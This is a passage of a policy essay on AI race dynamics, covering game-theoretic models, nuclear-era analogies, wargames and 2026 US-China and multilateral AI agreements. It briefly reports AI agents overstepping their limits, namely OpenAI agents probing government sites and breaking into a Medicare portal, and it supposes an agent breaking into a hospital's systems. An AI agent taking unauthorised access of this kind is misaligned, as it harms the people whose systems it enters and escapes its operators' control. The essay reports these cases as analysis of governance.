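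James Fearon questions whether there would be reason to panic. In his essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, he argues that AGI won't end mutual nuclear vulnerability. A state could not be confident of destroying all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons at once, or of stopping every missile, because it could never rehearse either task in real conditions and the rival would have many ways to respond. Even a huge economic and military lead would not make it safe to invade a nuclear power.

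If Fearon is right, L is much smaller than MAIM assumes. With L at 15 instead of 100, for example, a state that would lose 17 by striking should not strike even if it is certain that its rival will succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, think superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether, and this may be the most important disagreement between them and their critics. Countries without nuclear weapons can take little reassurance from Fearon's argument. He is more worried that AGI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction, the kind of danger that leads to cooperation in Root's last game.

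Karl Mueller of RAND, however, argues in the same collection that fear of a disarming strike could cause a preventive attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. Sarah Kreps thinks a faster and more open race would be safer because it would shorten the period in which states have to guess. Miles Brundage disagrees, because competitive pressure for speed already leads developers to neglect safety and security.

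### The Rideout strategy

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply the idea to AI. They want the United States to make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and to develop ways of countering rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities. The aim is to avoid a disaster however the AI race turns out, rather than to win the race or slow it.

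Resilience lowers d, the chance that a rival's strike works. Better defences lower L, the harm a state suffers if its rival gets ahead. In the original example, halving either d or L raises the threshold for a strike from 17% to 34%. If the target is resilient and the state considering a strike has good defences, both are halved and the threshold rises to 68%. If both states followed the strategy, each would have less to gain from attacking the other and less to fear from waiting.

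The difficulty is getting there. MAIM needs AI projects to stay vulnerable, while Rideout protects them, and a rival might take that protection as preparation for a bid for dominance and attack before it is finished. States could reduce this risk by building defences against rivals' AI before hardening their own projects, or by pairing the hardening with reassurance. Mueller's essay suggests transparency or technology-sharing as ways to make peace more attractive than an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, similarly proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. (Mueller and Mazarr also co-wrote the RAND critique of MAIM, so these are not independent second opinions.)

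Rideout also offers less protection against loss of control. Defences against a rival's army might not stop a superintelligence that nobody controls, whereas sabotage could in principle stop someone from building it. Delaney thinks the choice depends partly on how bad a nuclear war would be and how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without a long pause. Someone who thinks researchers almost certainly can't do this might accept some risk of war to force a slowdown, but there is less reason to take that risk if safety research looks more promising.

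## How the models fare against history, exercises and the events of 2026

A model of an AI race can help in three ways. It can predict what states will do. It can identify what their choices depend on, such as the size of the winner's advantage, even if nobody can predict the choices. Or it can show that an argument is invalid by giving a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

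These uses need different evidence. A prediction has to match what states later do. A variable matters if states act differently when it changes. A single counterexample, even an invented one, is enough to show that an argument has a gap, whatever states do.

### Two cases from the nuclear age

The United States started building an atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would get one first. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and handed the research to civilians, who never got a reactor to work. The Manhattan Project began in earnest the same year. American investigators did not learn how little Germany had achieved until November 1944, when they captured a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg.

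In the models where states know each other's capability, a leader that far ahead can slow down and take every precaution without being overtaken. For two years the United States didn't know how far ahead it was, so those models don't describe its position. A bigger problem for the models is that it didn't slow down when it found out. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly everyone else kept working through Germany's surrender in May 1945 and up to the first test in July.

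They had other reasons by then. The war with Japan was still going on, and General Leslie Groves, who was in charge, later testified that he had seen the Soviet Union as the enemy from about two weeks after he took over. A modeller can account for this by adding Japan or replacing one rival with another, but only after the fact.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a state that can't see its rival's capability still knows how probable each level of capability is. The American officials who feared a Soviet missile lead in the late 1950s had those probabilities wrong. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this supposed "missile gap" in 1960. Satellite photographs had disproved it by the autumn of 1961, yet by 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Air Force had wanted more, so the photographs may have limited the build-up.

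Both cases count against predictions based on the rival's true position. They suggest that fear of a rival matters most at the start of a large programme, which then acquires purposes and supporters of its own, but two cases from one country can't establish this.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, hard to detect and mostly privately controlled. Hatz replies that the comparison can supply useful concepts and warnings even where the two technologies differ.

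Some of the warnings in the reviewed works concern factors that most race models leave out. Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies got round the Manhattan Project's security. He concludes that rivals in an AI race would stay close behind even a very secretive leader, leaving the leader little time for safety research at the end. Barnhart emphasises the role of prestige in the Space Race. A state that races for prestige may carry on even if the technology gives it no power over anyone. Many of the 43 works return to the same few episodes, so they do not amount to 43 separate tests.

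### Role-playing the race

Exercises let researchers watch how people act in an invented crisis. RAND's Day After AGI exercises simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee, the senior group within the US National Security Council. Girven, one of the team behind them, reports 52 two-hour sessions in about a year, with nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a session. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders.

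*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first heard from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support. A facilitator played the national security adviser, and the players had to advise the president on how to respond.

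The players' recommendations depended on what they believed about reaching AGI first. Those who thought it would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Players who emphasised safety would have given up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

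These beliefs correspond closely to the winner's advantage and the harm from a catastrophe in the models. The exercise therefore supports the claim that these variables matter, but only modestly, because nobody changed the players' beliefs to see whether their recommendations changed too.

The exercise provides less evidence about how two states would react to each other, because every participant played an American official and China's moves came from a script. Players also had to judge whether the claims about AI capabilities were true, a problem that most models leave out. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND has since used the format for a shared danger, a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report in the series, describes ten of these pandemic exercises with 119 participants.

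In Intelligence Rising, a game developed by researchers in Oxford and Cambridge, two teams typically play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. Each turn represents two years. Every team chooses up to two policy actions and allocates its research effort without knowing what the others are doing. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

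In almost every game, the facilitator gave the team about to deploy the most advanced AI an explicit chance to delay because of safety concerns, but no team took it. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop AI jointly, and when one did, usually at least one well-resourced team broke it. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it. Some players did pause before anyone had reached AGI, and this often prevented a catastrophe.

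Much of this fits the models. Promises lose their force near the end of a game, and Tan's states launch at an expected loss rather than let a rival launch first. The attacks also fit Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. But the threat of attack is meant to deter the leader, and it hadn't done so in those games.

The design of the game could explain the same results. Players knew when the last turn was coming, and they didn't have to live with the consequences. To test an agreement, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it wanted to defect, which itself suggested defecting. The designers also wrote the rules so that companies would outpace governments that didn't act early, which could account for their observation that governments acted too late.

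Most groups came from circles interested in AI strategy and AI risk, and the people playing China's leaders were mainly Americans and Europeans. The three facilitators had helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. They completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues openly acknowledge most of these problems.

Role-play can reveal a flaw in a plan, or something sensible people might do that the planners hadn't considered, but it can't show how often real leaders would do it. The "no team in 43 games" result comes from one set of rules and players from a fairly small social circle.

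*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) shows how much the rules of a simulation can affect its outcome. It describes 21 simulated nuclear crises in which the players were AI models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. These results are not a guide to how human leaders behave, but a designer who had tried only one kind of scenario would have misjudged both models.

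### A laboratory test

Fernández Domingos and Han gave up realism for control in their online race. They set the payoffs, so their results can test a game-theoretic prediction directly. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the winner got a prize of 100 units on top of the payoffs from each round. A player who always chose the unsafe option had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything after winning or tying, depending on the version of the game.

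Suppose each player picks one option and sticks to it. Their rules give roughly these average payoffs:

| Chance of a setback | Both safe | Unsafe, rival safe | Both unsafe | Safe, rival unsafe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | Deadlock |
| **60%** | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | Stag hunt |
| **90%** | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | Stag hunt |

In the 60% version, a player should choose safety only if the rival is at least 68% likely to do the same, but in the 90% version a 3% likelihood is enough. Players should therefore have been much more careful in the 90% version, but they were not much more careful than in the 60% version.

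Real players could switch between options, so the comparison is inexact. For example, a single unsafe step could beat a rival who always played safe. But Fernández Domingos and Han also analysed a version with four strategies, two of which copy the rival's last move. In that version too, unsafe play was an equilibrium at 60%, and safe play was the only equilibrium at 90%.

They then found a model that roughly reproduced what people did. To get the best fit, they had to make its simulated players respond weakly to payoffs and often change strategy at random. A model adjusted this way can describe a past experiment, but that is little reason to trust its forecast of the next one.

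In the experiment, the rival's last move was the strongest predictor of whether a player took risks. Players were more likely to switch to playing safe after their rival had done so, so restraint may spread in the same way as recklessness. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these patterns do not prove cause and effect.

### The pauses and pledges of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

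Six months later Anthropic paused some of its work anyway, suspending its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

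In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He insisted that China must not overtake the United States in the meantime.

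Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown.

Trump dismissed these calls and said he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. In Beijing, an editorial in the state-backed Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", Chen reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI as Cold War tactic*. The editorial was not a government statement.

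Anthropic's dropped promise and Amodei's essay are easy to reconcile. The company won't hold back alone if its rivals are close, but it wants everyone to hold back together. A player would want the same in a prisoner's dilemma, or in a stag hunt if it didn't trust the others. The way to tell the two games apart is to find out whether Anthropic would race if its rivals had really stopped. The condition about a significant lead also fits the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can take more safety precautions the further ahead it is.

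A less flattering explanation is that a slowdown might suit the leader because it makes the leader harder to catch. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This explanation could be true even if Amodei means what he says.

The pauses followed security failures at both companies, so they weren't necessarily strategic moves against competitors. They do look like the behavior of a player for whom restraint is best whatever the others do. They also fit the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which slows down briefly when the danger is high enough.

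Trump's remark shows that he would rather win than lose. That is true of the players in all four games, so the remark does little to show which game applies. The Global Times editorial is also weaker evidence than it looks. Amodei had proposed a slowdown combined with tighter chip controls on China, and the editorial objected to China being shut out. A Chinese leader could reject that package and still want equal restraint on both sides.

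| Event | Games that fit | What would help to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic drops its promise** | Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt without trust, deadlock | Whether it restores the promise if its rivals make the same one |
| **Companies pause some training** | Restraint as a dominant strategy, a leader's brief slowdown, or no race game at all | Whether they pause over a danger that hasn't yet embarrassed them |
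| **Amodei's essay and the letter** | Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, or a leader protecting its lead | Whether companies keep to a joint slowdown without penalties |
| **Trump refuses to risk second place** | Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt without trust, deadlock | How he responds to a limit that China is visibly keeping |
| **The Global Times rejects the essay** | All four games | How Beijing responds to a limit that binds both countries equally |

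### Objections and the modellers' reply

Several games fit each event because only a small part of a player's preferences can be inferred from its conduct. Without ties, a player can rank four outcomes in 24 ways, so two players have 576 possible combinations of rankings. If both are racing and each is making its best reply to the other, each must prefer a joint race to holding back alone. That leaves 12 rankings for each player and 144 combinations, including the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and deadlock. Even known payoffs wouldn't always determine whether the players race, because racing and pacing are both equilibria in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

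A modeller therefore has a lot of freedom to pick a game that gives the desired answer, such as a stag hunt to support a treaty or deadlock to support racing. In the worked example, raising the harm assigned to a catastrophe from 2 to 6 turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and nobody can say which number is right.

The prize is just as hard to measure. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks which capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. Kreps and colleagues mention an article by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre that counts five AI races between the United States and China alone. A country could lead in some and trail in others, so a single number for the winner's advantage might be meaningless.

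Two-player models also leave out the politics inside each country. In the Intelligence Rising games, companies usually sided with their own governments, which gives some support to treating each country as one player. But in September 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies supported a slowdown, and the US president dismissed it.

Another objection is that many models treat the chance of disaster as fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei criticises the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because the people who build AI can make it more or less dangerous. This is a fair criticism of a model that gives every racing state the same 15% risk, but it applies less to the 2013 model and its successors, in which competitors choose how careful to be.

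Models can also affect the people they describe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted in 2025 that a race to AGI was under way. Rendall and colleagues think the prospect of AGI could set off an intense security dilemma, and observe that many Americans have come to believe a race is under way. If the real game is a stag hunt, a government that hears often enough that its rival is racing may start racing itself. The missile gap shows that a false belief can have this effect.

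Modellers can reply that their critics make the same assumptions without writing them down. Anyone who says that America must race because China will is assuming something about the number of players, what they want and what they know. Roussel and colleagues publish their thresholds, so a critic who doubts their 15% can put in another figure and see what changes. The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein has compared economic models to fables, which can teach something about a situation without forecasting how it will end. A model with two equilibria may not predict which one will occur, but that is still informative, because it means the outcome depends on what the players expect of each other.

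Models are useful for checking arguments. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, the players refuse to hold back alone but would both gain from an enforceable deal, so Anthropic's decision to drop its promise doesn't show that AI companies will never accept restraint. People who want cooperation can also be wrong if they assume that states in a stag hunt need only a little trust. In the worked example, when losing the race meant domination, each state had to be 75% sure that the other would cooperate.

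The defence is weaker when modellers give policy advice, because a government can't learn from a fable whether its own situation matches the story. For instance, whether to publish a system's capabilities depends on how decisive a small lead is, and nobody has measured that for AI. Advice that holds across several models is less vulnerable to this problem. Reducing how much the loser would suffer does not raise the risk in any of the three models that include this factor, so a government could try it without knowing which of the three is right.

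## What states have agreed so far

The United States and China have not agreed on a limit on frontier AI, so whether both would keep one is untested. Their agreements so far concern talks, warnings about accidents and human control of weapons. Other states have signed longer documents, often without the United States, China or both.

The strength of an agreement depends partly on its form. A treaty legally binds the states that ratify it, while a declaration only records what its signatories intend. A government that ignores a declaration loses some trust but breaks no law. After a summit, each government usually publishes its own summary, called a readout or fact sheet, and these can differ. An official's account in a later interview is even weaker evidence of what was agreed.

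### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping authorised talks on the dangers of AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Delegations met in Geneva the following May. People who were there told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Beijing sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The officials named in the newspaper's article are all American, and a Chinese delegate might have complained that Washington wouldn't discuss the policy that hurt China most.

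American officials disagree about what the Chinese delegation believed. Sullivan thinks Chinese leaders were less interested in AGI than Americans were, so loss of control seemed to have little to do with how China was using AI. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China is either uninterested in AGI or unaware of its risks. He thinks China is behind because it lacks compute, not because it chose a different goal.

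The disagreement matters for future talks. In the earlier worked example, a government that puts the damage from a catastrophe (C) at 2 will race whatever its rival does. If Beijing really thinks the danger is that small, only better evidence would change its mind. If it was bargaining, it might accept a limit in return for something such as chips.

The two countries reached their first agreement on AI six months later, in Peru in November 2024. Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in their published accounts of the meeting. The wording covers only the decision to launch, so it doesn't stop either country from using AI to detect incoming missiles or advise the people who decide. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks but found that it wasn't particularly interested.

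Claude Mythos changed that in spring 2026. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and its abilities alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. Before Trump flew to Beijing in May, a senior official told reporters that the two countries should set up a channel of communication on AI. But Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that almost no US policymakers wanted formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race.

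Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026), the meeting put AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. American specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new channels would achieve. Officials were still preparing an AI dialogue in July, when Reuters first reported the plan (Asia Times, 2026).

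The September summit between Trump and Xi in Washington produced the firmest commitments of the year. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for the two countries to report incidents to each other (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the incident channel and also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. AI was a small part of the visit. The fact sheet also covered drug precursors, coal and two pandas for the Atlanta zoo (reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026)).

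Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks, so the claim rests on Bessent's account.

In the interview, which Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, first as covering "any military decisions" and then "major military actions". An AI system that picks targets for a small drone strike might break the first version but not the second. He didn't explain what "involved" means. It could mean that a person checks each target, or that a person approves a whole operation once and leaves the rest to software.

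Those details matter because speed is one of the main reasons militaries want AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to act faster than its opponents. He thinks that unless someone defines which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covers much less than Bessent's version, but both governments published it, so each can quote it to the other.

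### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American company's AI agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. China sees an intrusion from the United States and can't tell whether a government ordered it. An incident channel would let the United States explain before China retaliates.

In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. In 1987, they agreed to set up centres staffed around the clock. An AI channel would need four similar parts.

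The first is domestic reporting, because a government can't pass on what it doesn't know. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need to make major AI companies report serious incidents. The United States has part of such a system in its state reporting laws and the Super Intelligence Force's instruction to laboratories. But California's law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone is hurt or killed, so it probably wouldn't have covered the Medicare break-in. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. Those rules mainly concern harm to networks in China and might not cover a Chinese developer whose agent broke into a foreign network.

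The two governments would also have to agree on a threshold for reporting incidents to each other. Triolo suggests reporting unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, Triolo's threshold would have required a notice, but Chan's probably would not have, because the damage was slight. A low threshold gives earlier warnings but might produce so many trivial ones that important ones are missed.

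Someone also has to answer when the other side calls. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. The Super Intelligence Force or the federal testing centre could run the American end. China has no obvious counterpart, because its AI safety association has no power over developers.

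The last part is protection for secrets. A useful warning might reveal what a new model can do, how it got out or which weakness it exploited, all of which the recipient could use. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts depends on how the two sides handle such information.

Suppose that sending a notice about an intrusion does a government 5 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets. If it keeps quiet, there is a chance q that the rival traces the intrusion and takes it for a deliberate attack, which would do 40 units of harm. The government sends the notice if 40q is more than 5, or q is above 12.5%. If good confidentiality rules reduce the harm from a notice to 2, the threshold falls to 5%. Without such rules, each government would mostly report intrusions the other was about to discover anyway.

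A notice also has to be believable, since a state that had attacked on purpose would want to call it an accident. Early notice helps, because an attacker rarely warns its victim before the victim has noticed anything. OpenAI took about four weeks to tell Australia about a breach its own staff had already recorded. A government that waited that long to tell a rival would have trouble convincing the rival that the intrusion was accidental.

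By early December 2026, the channel consisted of a public commitment and incomplete domestic reporting rules. Neither government appears to have published a threshold, named contacts, set rules for confidential information or announced that the channel was in use. Sisson thinks even a modest agreement could provide a basis for later ones. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow.

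### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. Both are open to the whole world but have almost no power. The Nordic countries had welcomed the start of consultations on the bodies' design earlier that year (Permanent Mission of Sweden to the UN's *Nordic Statement at the Intergovernmental consultations* (2025)).

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms as individuals, not as delegates of their governments. The UN General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. They summarise the evidence on AI's benefits and risks but don't tell governments what to do. Military AI is outside their remit, and they can't make companies hand over data.

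On 21 September 2026 the panel released its first brief, on AI safety and the risk of losing human control (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026). In the brief, the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" (Aguirre, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres invited experts from AI companies and safety institutes to work with the panel, which will depend on such volunteers for much of what it learns about unreleased models.

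The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where all UN members can discuss the panel's findings. The UN General Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Each ends with a summary by the chairs, so governments don't have to agree on a common text.

The UN Security Council could do much more, because it can make decisions that bind every UN member, including orders to impose sanctions. But the United States and China can each veto such decisions. On 23 September 2026 the Council heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, who asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. A day earlier Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI, which makes a binding resolution very unlikely while he is president.

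Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) with the support of 22 leaders, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore. The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing and independent evaluation before release, and asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

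The Call is not binding and doesn't specify what the thresholds would be. The United States, China, Britain and France, four of the five countries with a Security Council veto, weren't on the first list of signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Britain and France later signed a declaration in Paris that refers approvingly to the Call.

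### Summits and testing institutes

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. The declaration set no limits on AI, but the summit led to the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the science chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

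At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU planned to agree on the thresholds at which AI risks would become severe. They also wanted their safety institutes to share data for evaluations and make their testing guidelines compatible, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. China didn't sign their statement. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, ended without agreement on common thresholds. China signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

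Companies made a stronger promise in Seoul than governments did. Sixteen of them, including Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to set thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause, and there was no summit secretariat or court to decide whether it was still keeping its Seoul promise.

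The same month, India hosted the next summit in New Delhi. More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration. The summit's focus had shifted to spreading the benefits of AI, and the commitments were again voluntary. The summits show a rough trade-off between getting both the United States and China to sign and securing strong commitments, since the texts both have signed require very little of them.

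National AI institutes work together through a network that began in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members, which don't include China, run joint tests and compare their methods. If two institutes test the same model in different languages and get different results, they can find out whether the model or the test caused the difference. The network can't order a company to cooperate, so each member depends on the access to models it has in its own country.

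### A treaty and two voluntary codes

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has written the only broad international treaty on AI. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024. Britain, the EU, Canada, Japan and the United States have signed it, but China has not. The treaty binds only those that ratify it, which the United States has not done. It takes effect after five states, including three Council members, have ratified it.

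Parties to the treaty must assess AI's risks to human rights and give people ways to challenge harmful uses. They don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, and it excludes national defence entirely. It also generally exempts research on systems that aren't yet in use, so it would do little about a dangerous training run. Governments must report to the other parties on how they carry it out, but the treaty doesn't provide a court to hear complaints between them or inspectors to visit developers.

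The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, took a lighter approach in 2023 with the Hiroshima process. Its code of conduct asks developers to assess risks before and after release, secure their models and report what they find. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, publishes companies' own accounts of how they follow the code. About 20 companies and other organisations took part in the first round in 2025. Nobody checks these accounts, though a company that publishes a false one could face embarrassment or a lawsuit.

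The OECD has also written a common format for incident reports, which could save the United States and China some work if both adopted it. China isn't an OECD member, but both countries belong to the G20, which in 2019 endorsed AI principles based on the OECD's. Those principles are too general to settle any dispute about a particular model.

### China's proposed organisation

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. China presents it as a way to share AI with poorer countries and coordinate rules and standards. According to Asia Times, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai a year later. Such partners could give the organisation a large membership even if the United States stayed out.

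China's organisation appeals to developing countries because few of them have a frontier developer or a testing institute, and many would rather have cheap models, training and compute than another declaration about loss of control. Critics in the West suspect that China mainly wants to export its own technology and standards. The organisation could serve both purposes. China's published plans are much more specific about cooperation and access than about inspecting developers, including Chinese ones.

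### The Paris declaration

On 9 November 2026 Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, companies and experts, in Paris and online. He wrote afterwards that he had "secured commitments from everyone", according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). The Élysée published the text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has 18 signatures.

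Nine of the eighteen signatories are states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The other nine are companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

The strongest promise is that developers will build mechanisms to stop any model they control, including during training and internal use, which many AI rules leave out. But a shutdown mechanism wouldn't have prevented OpenAI's break-ins in the summer of 2026, because the company could already stop its agents but noticed too late that it needed to.

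Signatories also promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agree to publish evaluation results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings, and to create a public repository, which could hold test methods and results. The repository would let a country without its own institute, such as Sierra Leone, learn from British or French tests. The commitment to independent evaluation of a company's models is weaker. Developers will support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text does not specify who decides when it is appropriate.

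Signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. How much this requires depends on the country. In France, the EU's AI Act gives this commitment some legal content, while Britain has no binding standards for frontier developers.

The commitments on incidents are the most cautious. Signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify serious incidents and sharing information about them quickly, and they will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments do commit to offer whistleblowers confidential channels, which might reveal some incidents that companies would rather keep quiet.

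The declaration has no deadlines or penalties, and it assigns nobody to check whether signatories comply. The French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*), and that criticism is fair. But a company that signed can no longer credibly call shutdown mechanisms for internal models unreasonable, and legislators could cite its signature when they write a law.

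### Britain's plan for Manchester

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 from the United States in December 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the leaders' summit. *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, in International Business Times UK, gives the summit's dates as 27–28 November 2027. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world couldn't wait that long to act.

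The proposal has four guardrails, according to 10 Downing Street:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage risks;
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish draft international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The compact is so far only a British proposal, as the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan notes, and would set limits on acceptable risk without stopping AI development.

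Burnham's main difficulty is that the G20 works by consensus, so any member can block a text. Its members include the United States, China, India, the EU and the African Union. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", though he added that "we have to watch" the technology. British officials have therefore considered something like a "coalition of the willing", according to a Politico analysis that the Greek site enikos.gr summarised on 4 December in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. One person who knows of the discussions said success would be a huge victory for middle powers.

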